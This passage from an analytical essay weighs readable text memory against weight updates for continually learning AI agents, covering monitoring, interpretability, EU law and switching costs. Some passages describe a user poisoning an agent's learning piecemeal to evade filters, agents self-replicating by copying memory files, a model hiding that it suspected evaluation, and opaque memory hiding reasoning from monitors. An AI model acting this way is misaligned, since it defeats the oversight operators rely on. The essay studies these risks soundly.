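so the same question can get a different answer next month. For a frozen system without memory, *z* never changes. The state is far too large to examine directly. Evaluators would instead track a behavioral profile, which covers what the agent can do and what it tends to do, such as how often it refuses a request. The sequence of profiles is the agent's trajectory.

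Evaluators would produce such trajectories in a sandbox before release. They would run many copies of the agent over many sessions with ordinary and malicious simulated users. At intervals, they would switch off learning and measure each copy's profile. For the support agent, one group of copies might serve patient customers and another customers who protest at every refusal. If the second group pays twice as many unjustified refunds as the first after 200 sessions, the wholesaler learns of the risk before the agent serves real customers.

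The results could also train a predictive monitor, a model that forecasts an agent's later profile from its current state and upcoming inputs. An operator could then pause the agent before it becomes too generous. This approach covers both text memory and weight updates, and the researchers want evaluators to begin with the memory systems already in use.

They also explain why the forecasts might fail. In a chaotic system, a tiny initial difference δ₀ grows roughly as

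δ(*t*) ≈ δ₀e^(λ*t*), with λ > 0.

If the difference between two agents doubled with every session, it would be about a million times as large after twenty sessions. Measuring the starting state ten times more precisely would extend a useful forecast by only three or four sessions. We don't know whether learning agents behave this way. A single pair of runs from nearly identical starting states can demonstrate chaos, but finding pairs that stay close together can't rule it out for untested starting states, however many pairs are tested.

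An agent may also settle into one of several stable patterns, and the sandbox may show only the harmless ones. Stored notes can produce such a pattern by reinforcing themselves. Claude's wrong note about the Pokémon Center is a small example. Each time Claude fell from the ledge, it drew a conclusion that fitted the note.

Pacchiardi and colleagues recommend designing agents that are easier to forecast. The update rule can be contractive, meaning it brings two slightly different states closer together. An agent can stop accumulating experience once it reaches the limit of reliable prediction, and a circuit-breaker can pause or reverse its learning when the monitor can no longer track it. No experiments support these proposals, and developers would adopt them voluntarily. Reversing learning also requires a saved state to return to, which is another reason to keep old versions.

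### Bounded and legible updates

A 2026 series on the forum LessWrong sorts continual learning by two properties that explain much of the table. The third post, *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, defines an update as unbounded if it lets an agent drift arbitrarily far from the version its developer tested, and as legible if people can read what changed. Both properties are matters of degree.

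An operator can read each change to an agent's text files, and can remove the notes if the agent has drifted too far. An encrypted summary is opaque, but its effect is limited because the model underneath stays the same and the operator can throw the summary away. Cartridges and adapters are also opaque, but the operator can detach them. An adapter can still change the agent's behavior a great deal while it is attached. Repeated updates to all the weights of a shared model are opaque and have no built-in limit. These updates worry the LessWrong writers most, especially if many agents share them.

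Being able to read the memory also helps an operator control what enters it. A malicious user could teach an agent something dangerous one harmless-looking example at a time, without triggering a filter on the conversations. If the agent writes down what it has learned, a filter can check the note that combines those examples. If the agent learns through weight updates, there is no such note, and the filter can check only the separate conversations.

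The same post gives an argument for training during deployment. When an agent misbehaves in a situation nobody foresaw, the developer could quickly train it to handle such cases, which might work more reliably than adding a line to its instructions. A developer on a cycle like Cursor's could also add some training in good conduct before each release. This is a fair point, because a written rule helps only if the agent applies it. But the developer would still have to find the misbehavior first, and legible memory makes that easier.

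### What readable memory does not guarantee

An agent might not act on its notes as written. According to *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, Ben Rank and Maksym Andriushchenko have argued that storing memories in natural language will make memory faithfulness and memory monitoring new research topics. Memory faithfulness is whether a note influences the agent in the way its text suggests. A similar question already exists for chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, which may omit what decided the answer.

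The wholesaler can test faithfulness by changing a note and repeating the task. Suppose the file says the hotel's limit is $500 because the account manager approved it. If an employee changes the figure to $200 in a copy of the file and the agent still pays $350, something other than the note determined the payment. The agent may have taken the limit from an earlier message, or it may pay whenever a customer is angry. This test is easy to run on one important note but impractical for every combination of notes in a large store.

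An operator may also learn little from an accurate note. "Handle this customer as discussed" may be enough for a model that can open the old conversation, but a person reading only the file can't tell what was discussed.

People can't read a large store, and testers can't easily imitate one. An evaluator can fill a store with invented notes, but notes from months of real work depend on one another. For example, the agent may have written one because of a refund it paid in May, which followed from a note it made in March. The LessWrong writers doubt that a developer could reproduce such chains before release. Because the store is text, language models can search and monitor it for the operator, but the operator then depends on their judgment.

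Text files are also easy to copy. The notes that make the support agent useful may fit in a few megabytes, and they work with any capable model. A thief who takes the folder gets the hotel owner's bank details in plain text. Agents could copy the files too. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* discusses a scenario in which agents reproduce by copying the files that define their personality and behavior and using them to start new agents. An agent whose learning is in its weights would first have to get those weights out of the company's systems, so text is riskier in this respect.

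The LessWrong writers still worry more about shared memory that nobody can read than about shared text, and their reasoning seems right. An operator can restrict who may copy a folder, record each access and compare the copies. If an unwanted goal spreads through shared text, the operator can find it by searching. If it spreads through an opaque store, the operator might notice only that many agents have started to behave alike.

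### Whether interpretability could make weights readable

The case for text would be weaker if researchers could read weights directly. Barez hopes that interpretability, the study of how a neural network's internal workings produce its behavior, could replace some of the tests that expire. If researchers knew, for example, which 50 internal features make a model refuse harmful requests, they could check those features after every update, before the model's behavior visibly changed. But researchers lack mature methods for following features while a model learns, because existing methods are designed for models that aren't changing.

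The largest interpretability teams have become less ambitious about explaining whole networks. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, December 2025) announced that Google DeepMind's team had moved from reverse-engineering models to more immediate safety problems. Anthropic's team had a long-term aim of breaking a network into understandable components and explaining how they interact. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 3, 2026) reported that the team now concentrates on work likely to improve safety within 18 months.

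Translating a model's activity into words has gone better. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, take an activation *h*, the list of numbers inside a model at one point in its work. One copy of the model turns *h* into a short description, and a second copy tries to reconstruct *h* from the description alone. In its simplest form, training reduces the error

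‖*h* − R(V(*h*))‖²,

where V writes the description and R reconstructs the numbers. A description that leaves out something important makes the reconstruction worse. In tests before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the method revealed cases where the model believed that it was being evaluated but didn't say so. The training rewards good reconstruction and doesn't directly reward accurate explanations, so the researchers checked their findings with other methods.

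This technique describes what a model is processing at one moment. If someone asks the agent about the hotel, the description might mention a $500 limit. But an operator can't use it to list everything in the weights, so the operator would have to think of the right question first. With a folder of notes, the operator can open files it never thought to ask about.

*I Can See Everything*, by the blogger thezvi, discusses Nick Cammarata's finding at the company Goodfire that individual neurons in large models are much easier to understand than researchers had believed. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimated that about 90% of neuron poles (the positive and negative directions in which neurons respond) have one main function. The blogger considers the result important but disagrees with some commentators' conclusion that interpretability is nearly solved. To find and delete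 one hotel's terms, an operator would need to know much more than that a neuron responds to contracts, because those terms may depend on many neurons that serve other purposes.

As of December 2026, interpretability can supplement readable memory but can't replace it. Anthropic runs monitors based on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, though Lindsey says they aren't yet reliable enough to be the main defense. The need for these monitors is growing, because Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve more problems than earlier Claude models without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. An agent that does more of its reasoning without writing it out may also leave more out of its notes.

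### What EU law requires

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right to have their personal data erased in certain circumstances, for example when a company no longer needs it for its original purpose. The owner of a small hotel can use this right for her name, address and bank details, but a hotel chain can't use it to remove its commercial terms, because the GDPR protects people, not companies. The wholesaler must respond within one month, or three in complicated cases. It may keep the signed contract if tax law requires that, but that doesn't justify leaving copies in the agent's memory. The owner also has the right to have inaccurate data corrected.

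The law doesn't exempt data because it is in a model's weights, but regulators have disagreed about when weights contain personal data. Hamburg's data protection commissioner argued in July 2024 that language models don't store any. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, took a stricter view in Opinion 28/2024 that December. Under that opinion, a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if the chance of extracting the data is insignificant, considering all the means someone is reasonably likely to use. If a company trained its model unlawfully, a regulator can order it to delete the data or even the whole model. The experiments on rounding and fine-tuning show that when a model doesn't output a person's data, that doesn't prove the data is gone.

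The EU's AI Act adds duties on logging and continued learning, mainly for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants. A wholesaler's refund agent would not normally count as high-risk. High-risk systems must automatically record events throughout their lifetime, and both the provider and the company using the system must generally keep the logs under their control for at least six months. The Act doesn't specify that the logs must include each change to an agent's memory. If the logs contain personal data, the company also has to make sure that the agent doesn't relearn that data from them.

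For high-risk systems that keep learning after release, the provider must reduce the risk that biased outputs become inputs for later learning. A substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment, the check that a system meets the Act's requirements. Changes don't count as substantial if the provider defined them in advance and the first assessment covered them. In practice, this favors bounded updates, because a provider can describe in advance how an agent will add notes to a store or adjust a small adapter, but can hardly do so for a model that may change in any way.

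These high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026. Under changes that EU negotiators agreed in May 2026, they start on December 2, 2027 for uses such as recruitment and on August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. Developers of general-purpose models have had duties under the Act since August 2, 2025. They must keep their technical documentation, including evaluation results, up to date, although many open models are exempt. The Act sets no interval for renewing those results, so a developer that changes its model every five hours would have to decide how often to renew them.

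## Whether competition will replace readable memory with weight updates

Readable memory makes an agent easier to correct and its operator's legal duties easier to meet, but competition could still push operators to abandon it. The argument that this will happen has three premises: agents that update their weights will perform better on valuable work, companies that use them will win customers from companies that don't, and no company will forgo that gain for the sake of oversight. If all three are true, operators will give up readable memory one after another, including those who would have preferred to keep it.

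### Experience that developers leave unused

Dwarkesh Patel defends the first premise in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (June 2026). Developers improve their models largely through reinforcement learning on tasks whose results a program can check. Patel argues that a task also has to be "grindable", meaning thousands of copies of the agent can attempt it under identical conditions. Software tasks can meet this condition because a developer can copy the software as often as it likes. An online purchase is just as easy to check, but Amazon would block a thousand agents that tried the same checkout. A court case or a new business can take years, and nobody can replay it with one decision changed.

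For such work, the most useful evidence appears only after release, when the model makes mistakes inside real organizations. Patel estimates that 30% to 50% of a lab's computing goes to serving users, and says this does almost nothing to improve the model. Whatever an agent works out during a session is wasted unless it is trained into the weights.

Patel also gives the opposing view, that a large enough context window could hold the six months of experience a new employee needs to become productive. Epoch AI's *The huge potential implications of long context inference* estimates that a million tokens hold at most half an hour of computer work recorded as screenshots, and ten billion hold about eight months. If text and audio are enough, 40 million tokens might hold several months, but that is still about forty times the window of today's leading models. In a model with the dimensions of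 Llama 3 70B, the KV cache for 40 million tokens would take up 13 terabytes, enough to fill the memory of 164 H100 chips.

However, Patel's reason for wanting weight updates also explains why they are hard. He grants that models need vastly more examples than people do to learn something in training. An agent that handles six difficult refunds a month produces very little training data. Cursor avoided this problem by pooling the sessions of all its users, which works for habits that many of them want. A company that wants its agent to learn from only its own few cases needs a training method that requires fewer examples. Until somebody finds one, a written note makes better use of a single case.

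Developers may also hesitate for reasons of control. *Perspectives on continual learning*, a survey of about ten AI safety researchers, reports one respondent's view that labs have held back because they can't know what users will write, and so can't control what the model will learn.

### Knowledge that may not fit in text

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues in *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* (March 2026) that notes and long contexts address the wrong problem because they only keep track of information, while real continual learning also produces knowledge, including new ways of thinking about a subject. In his view, no system of notes could give a 15-year-old what a world expert gains from twenty years of work, and no context window could turn GPT-2 into GPT-5. He also believes that if a model had in its context window a textbook on a new science, wildly different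 from anything in its training data, it could not understand, criticize and extend that science unless its weights changed.

Others think that attention already does some of this work. The economist Samuel Hammond, whom the survey quotes, points out that in simple cases an attention layer carries out something like a training step. Take a tiny model that predicts *y* as *Wx* and starts with *W* = 0. One gradient step on the squared error over examples (*xᵢ*, *yᵢ*) gives *W* = η Σ *yᵢxᵢ*ᵀ, so the prediction for a new input *x* is

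*Wx* = η Σ *yᵢ*(*xᵢ*·*x*).

A simplified attention layer computes the same sum if its keys are the *xᵢ*, its values are the *yᵢ* and its query is *x*. A model that reads examples can therefore behave as if it had trained on them briefly. Byrnes accepts that context can imitate a few training steps, but denies that it can imitate millions, in which each new idea builds on earlier ones.

His argument is about inventing whole fields, which few customers pay for. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* quotes him as saying that this kind of open-ended learning is impossible for language models, and that if he is wrong, it will require weight updates. So he is not predicting that language models with weight updates will win. If he is right that they can't learn this way, a different kind of AI may displace both text files and today's models.

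*Why We Need Continual Learning* (Aubakirova and Bornstein, 2026) relates the argument more closely to ordinary business and surveys startups in the field. Aubakirova and Bornstein write for Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm. Investors have a financial interest in new markets, so the article's case for continual learning needs more checking than its concessions.

They compare external memory to an enormous filing cabinet. It can return any fact, but it has never had to compress what it holds, and compression makes a model find general patterns. Some knowledge is also hard to put into words, such as the texture that distinguishes a tumor from a harmless artifact in a scan. The newsletter Pathways AI argued similarly in August 2026 that even carefully structured interviews don't reliably get most of an expert's tacit knowledge into text.

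These examples support training, but not necessarily training during deployment. Tumors look much the same in many hospitals, so a developer can teach a model to recognize them before release. Weight updates in deployment have a clearer advantage where the knowledge is tacit, specific to one organization and too urgent to wait for the next model. For example, the wholesaler's best account manager may sense which angry customers are about to leave. Aubakirova and Bornstein also use Fermat's Last Theorem to ask whether frozen models could make real mathematical discoveries. Models have since solved open math problems, so mathematics is no longer a good example of what existing methods can't do.

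They concede that text-based methods work and may keep winning, and that labs are investing in designs that could keep an agent coherent for 20,000 steps instead of about 20. They also call the separation of training from deployment a boundary for safety, auditing and governance. Without that separation, users can gradually poison a model, and nobody can certify it once and for all. They expect a layered system in which context comes first, detachable modules handle specialization, and weight updates serve the hardest problems.

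### Why text may be enough

The opposing case starts from what most jobs require. In *Prosaic Continual Learning*, from early 2026, a writer called HunterJay proposes that a model should finish each task by writing short notes, which stay in its context window, and longer documentation, which it can open when needed. HunterJay illustrates this with invented numbers. An agent has a window of a million tokens and needs half of it for the task at hand. If it completes ten tasks a day and writes 1,000 tokens of notes for each, the other half lasts

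500,000 / (10 × 1,000) = 50 days.

If the agent writes only 1,000 tokens a day in total, the space for its notes lasts 500 days. By then a better model may be available to take over the notes and shorten them.

Carrying so many notes is expensive, though. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists Claude Fable 5.2 at $8 per million input tokens, or $0.20 for cached ones. Half a million tokens of notes would add $4 to a call without caching and $0.10 with it. An agent that makes 200 cached calls a day would spend $20 a day rereading its notes. Many companies can afford that, but a model already trained on the material could attract customers on price.

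An agent that keeps its memory as text can also make some of the connections that advocates of training consider the main advantage of training. The policy writer Dean Ball, also quoted in *Perspectives on continual learning*, described in February 2026 how Claude Opus 4.6 looks through his earlier projects before starting a new one. Without being told to make the connection, it might notice that a dataset had caused trouble with the same tool two months before, and plan around the problem. The agent still has to decide to look through the earlier work, but a stronger model will probably do so more often.

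HunterJay agrees with Byrnes that notes don't make a model more intelligent, but they disagree about whether it matters that this improvement has to wait for the next model. A wait of a few months is probably fine for a refund agent, but not for research that builds on its own discoveries every week. Nathan Lambert, quoted in Transformer, goes further than HunterJay and expects scaling existing systems to produce something indistinguishable from human learning.

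*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* reaches the opposite conclusion, that prompt-based methods are insufficient in most of the settings it tests. But it uses a small model without a searchable store, so its results are weak evidence about a leading model with a folder of files.

HunterJay also proposes training models to write better notes. A model would complete a task and write notes, and fresh copies would then use these on other tasks, most of them similar to the first. The reward would be roughly

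Σ (score on each later task) − λ × (length of the notes),

where λ sets the penalty for long notes. HunterJay has not tested this and warns that it could produce dense notes that are hard for people to read. The reward counts only how well another copy of the model understands them. Competition could therefore make text memory unreadable without any weight updates in deployment, which the argument for displacement overlooks.

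### The cost of serving many different models

Even if weight updates improve results, a separate model for each customer is expensive to run. To produce one token, a chip has to read the model's weights from memory. Providers normally process many customers' requests in a batch, so that one reading serves them all. If fifty customers share a model with 70 billion weights at 2 bytes each, the system reads 140 GB for each step of the batch. If each customer has a fully retrained copy, it reads 50 × 140 = 7,000 GB. If they share the model and each has a 1.4 GB adapter, it reads 140 + 50 × 1.4 = 210 GB.

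This gives companies a reason to avoid full copies, a weak reason to avoid adapters, and no reason to avoid Cursor's approach, in which every customer uses the same updated model. But a shared model can't safely store one customer's private terms, so companies using this cheapest form of weight updates still need to store those terms as text.

Pathways AI describes a possible way around this. A lab could give each user an agent that learns, then repeatedly average the agents' weights and send users copies of the merged model, which would diverge again. Merging often preserves much of what the separate models learned. This approach could work within one company, where departments may share some of what they know, but Pathways AI predicts that security and privacy concerns will rule it out between companies.

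### Pressure from open-weight models

According to *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, once continual learning methods are widespread, developers of open models will probably release agents whose weights can change without limit. If these agents perform much better than agents with readable memory, closed developers may feel they have to do the same, even if they would otherwise have judged such agents too risky.

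Companies can already train open models for their own purposes, as Cursor did with Composer 2. In November 2026 Cognition announced SWE-2.1, a coding model it had trained with reinforcement learning on a Moonshot base, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Models & labs*. SWE-2.1 shows that a company can train a competitive product without building its own base model, but not that customers want agents that keep learning after release.

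An operator that switches to an open model to get weight updates gives up the leading closed models. The training has to make up for the difference in capability before it brings any advantage. OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service to new jobs, so competition has not yet pushed every large developer toward customer-specific weights.

### Path dependence and the example of readable reasoning

The longer companies use text memory, the more they build around it. Their agents share files, their employees correct notes by hand, and their engineers trace mistakes to the notes that caused them. A weight-based system would have to be good enough to justify replacing all of this. If text becomes standard first, it could remain standard even when weight-based memory is slightly better.

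Despite path dependence, companies will change a design when they see enough benefit, particularly if the provider can make the change for all its customers at once. Anthropic abandoned Claude Code's vector index when agentic search worked better. OpenAI replaced readable summaries with encrypted ones despite the inconvenience to developers.

Chains of thought are a comparable case, because the leading models still write out much of their reasoning even though text limits how much information each step can pass on. When a model reasons in words, each step passes on one token, and choosing among 100,000 tokens conveys at most log₂(100,000) ≈ 17 bits. The model's internal activity might be a list of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each, which has room for 65,536 bits, so passing it on directly could in principle convey far more. But models learned to think in text from an enormous amount of human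 writing, and developers find the written reasoning useful for debugging and monitoring.

That example is only partly reassuring, because the reasoning of the newest models is already harder to monitor. Readability can decline gradually without anyone deciding to abandon it. Memory could become less readable in the same way if agents kept their text files but wrote less informative notes.

Companies have a commercial reason to keep memory as text that any model can use, because a note can last for years and pass from one model to its successor. Written reasoning lacks this advantage, since a chain of thought is useful for a single task. Readable memory and readable reasoning also depend on each other. As *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* explains, an agent that could read and write an opaque memory without producing text could carry out long reasoning there, and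 anyone monitoring its chain of thought would not see it.

### When an operator would switch

An operator would gain from switching to weight updates if

*V* > *M*/*H* + *R*/*T* + *D* + *S* + *L*.

*V* is the extra value per month over the best available text memory. *M* is the one-time cost of migration, spread over the *H* months the operator expects to use the new system. *R* is the cost of retraining for each new base model, and *T* is the number of months between base models. The last three terms are monthly costs: *D* for debugging without readable notes, *S* for serving a separate model or adapter, and *L* for the expected legal cost, including the cost of harder deletions.

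The figures in this example are invented. The wholesaler's agent handles 20,000 messages a month. Weight updates would let it settle another 3% of them without an employee, saving $5 each time, so *V* is 20,000 × 0.03 × $5 = $3,000. Migration costs $24,000 over 24 months, and retraining costs $6,000 every three months. The second column shows a company with ten times as many messages.

| Monthly amount | Wholesaler | Larger company |
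|---|---|---|
| Extra value, *V* | $3,000 | $30,000 |
| Migration, *M*/*H* | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Retraining, *R*/*T* | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Lost debugging, *D* | $500 | $2,000 |
| Serving, *S* | $400 | $4,000 |
| Legal cost, *L* | $300 | $3,000 |
| Total cost | $4,200 | $12,000 |

The wholesaler should keep its text files, but the larger company should switch, because migration and retraining cost the larger company no more than they cost the wholesaler. If this pattern holds, readable memory would disappear first at large companies and at developers that spread the cost of one round of training over all their customers.

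New base models currently arrive quickly. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, and 5.1 and 5.2 by November 9. If the wholesaler kept an open base model for a year instead of three months, retraining would cost $500 a month and the total would fall to $2,700, less than *V*. But the wholesaler would miss a year of improvements that a competitor with text notes gets at once, and that loss should be included in the equation too.

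The extra value is hard to estimate and will change, because better base models also write and use notes better. In Mirtaheri and colleagues' experiment, training an adapter added little to the gain from text records. A company should measure *V* against the text system it could have next year rather than its current one.

The inequality also leaves out harm to other people. If the agent retains the hotel owner's bank details, she bears much of the risk, and the wholesaler considers that risk only as far as the law or her complaints force it to. This is the best reason to take the third premise seriously, because each operator could make a sensible decision for itself while oversight becomes worse for everyone else.

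Better tools for reading weights would lower *D* and *L*. In a November 2026 blog post, Rikiya Takehi of MIT and colleagues reported that GPT-6 Astra had worked out from a small model's weights alone that the model played the video game Pong, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another's brains*. Astra also raised another small model's score on a math test from 7.9% to 48.1% by changing 0.016% of its weights, according to The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026). Both small models are thousands of times smaller than Astra, and recognizing a game is much easier than finding one hotel's contract. Still, if such methods worked on large models, they would encourage companies to switch and make the switch less harmful.

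The Rio Times article mainly describes a 27-billion-parameter model that edited its own weights. Its best edit raised its accuracy on unseen math problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. Three smaller versions either made no edit or damaged themselves. The researchers want a person to approve every model changed this way.

### Text for facts and weights for skills

Operators may not have to choose between readable memory and weight updates. The benchmark results suggest that they could store changing facts as text and train lasting skills into the weights.

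A recent experiment at Georgia Tech supports part of this division. Researchers invented a world, ParallelEvents, with 41 scenarios set between 2030 and 2035, such as a typhoon in Japan. Their method, Synapse, has a language model write news articles, questions, and right and wrong answers about these events, then trains another model on them. Inc. Russia reported in November 2026 that this raised Gemma 3's accuracy to 79.1%, compared with 53.7% for an alternative method. The advantage was greatest on questions that connect several events. But the trained models sometimes got exact figures wrong, such as a hurricane's wind speed, and database search handled those better. The researchers favor combining training with search.

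The results suggest that weights can hold facts as well as skills when the agent has to reason about how those facts relate, but that exact figures belong in text. The wholesaler might train an agent on how its contracts, suppliers and delivery routes are connected, and still have it look up every amount.

Devotion AI Labs, a startup, is trying another combination. Tech.eu's *Devotion AI Labs emerges from stealth to rethink enterprise AI* (2026) describes the startup's "conditioning models", which continuously learn how a company works and use this to refine prompts before they reach a larger, leading model. The customer can replace the leading model without losing what the conditioning model has learned. An operator could read each refined prompt to see what the conditioning model contributed to that answer, but the prompt would not show everything the model had learned.

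### Learners that stay inside the labs

Labs could also use agents with opaque, unlimited updates themselves and sell something safer. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* calls this plausible if neither open-weight competitors nor regulators prevent it. The labs would give a few trusted partners access for difficult research and regularly release tested snapshots to everyone else. Operators would get a frozen model, keep their own readable notes and replace the model when the next snapshot came out.

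The switching condition makes this outcome more likely than the public products alone suggest. A lab owns the base model, and for internal use it can serve one version to all its staff and doesn't need to be able to delete outside customers' data. Even a small speedup in its research could justify switching.

Labs already have much stronger models than they sell. On December 5, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reported that Anthropic had published measurements of three unreleased models from August, September and November. The November model scored well above Fable 5.2, the company's best released model. The measurements cover general ability and text prediction, so they don't show whether a model keeps learning in use, but they do show that public releases are a poor guide to what a lab is running internally. The most capable agents could therefore be running inside labs without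 readable memory, even if outside operators keep their own agents' memory fully readable.

### Forecasts and events by December 2026

*Perspectives on continual learning* collects forecasts from several prominent observers. Some are specific enough to compare with events:

| Forecast | Date | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*: the leading model's weights will change daily by early 2027 | April 2025 | Cursor updated a specialized model faster than this in March 2026; the labs' internal practice is unclear |
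| Dwarkesh Patel: even odds by 2032 that AI learns any white-collar job as easily as a person | June 2025 | Open |
| Andrej Karpathy: about a decade to fix agents' shortcomings, including continual learning | October 2025 | Open |
| Sholto Douglas: continual learning solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026 | December 2025 | Not met for weight updates in general-purpose products; partly met for text |
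| Zvi Mowshowitz: solved mainly through skills and context, clearly so within the year | February 2026 | Right about the method, doubtful about how well it works |

Douglas works at Anthropic, whose chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in 2025 that continual learning might be easier than it seemed. Anthropic made progress in 2026, but the products it announced, such as memory stores and dreaming, change text rather than model weights. TecAdmin reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all released new flagship models within ten days in November. Fable 5.2 came with a version number, a knowledge cutoff of June 2026 and a promise to keep it available for at least a year. This is how companies sell a model they have trained and then frozen, although a version name doesn't rule out small changes, as Composer showed.

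Whether the progress with text was "satisfying" is partly subjective. In Anthropic's tests, notes helped Claude but also misled it. In August, Pathways AI still described continual learning as a huge missing capability. With less than four weeks of the year left, Douglas's prediction looks too optimistic. Mowshowitz came closer because he expected most of the progress to come from text.

Google has published the most detailed plan for moving experience into weights. *Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and Mirrokni, 2026) presented the method in June, and Google Research described it to a wider audience on October 27. While awake, the model holds new information in fast, temporary memory. During sleep, it first transfers selected information to new parameters in slower parts of the network, to avoid overwriting old knowledge, and clears the temporary memory. It then generates practice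 examples by mixing material from different fields, filters them and trains on those that remain.

In tests on new languages, the model's performance on earlier ones hardly fell. Search Engine Journal notes that the experiments used Qwen models with 1.7 billion and 8 billion weights, that the new facts came from documents rather than conversations, and that Google did not say how much computing a sleep cycle takes or give any plan for a product. Operators would be able to correct an error easily only before the sleep cycle. After that, it would be as hard to correct as any other fact in the weights.

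Researchers disagree widely on these questions. Five of the seven who answered the survey's question about the next three years gave less than a 50% chance that agents with continual learning would become widespread. Yet four of six thought it more likely than not that the first AI systems able to do most paid work would be continual learners. According to Search Engine Journal, Google's method will have remained a line of research if no Google model announcement mentions updates between releases, or anything like a sleep cycle, within about 18 months.
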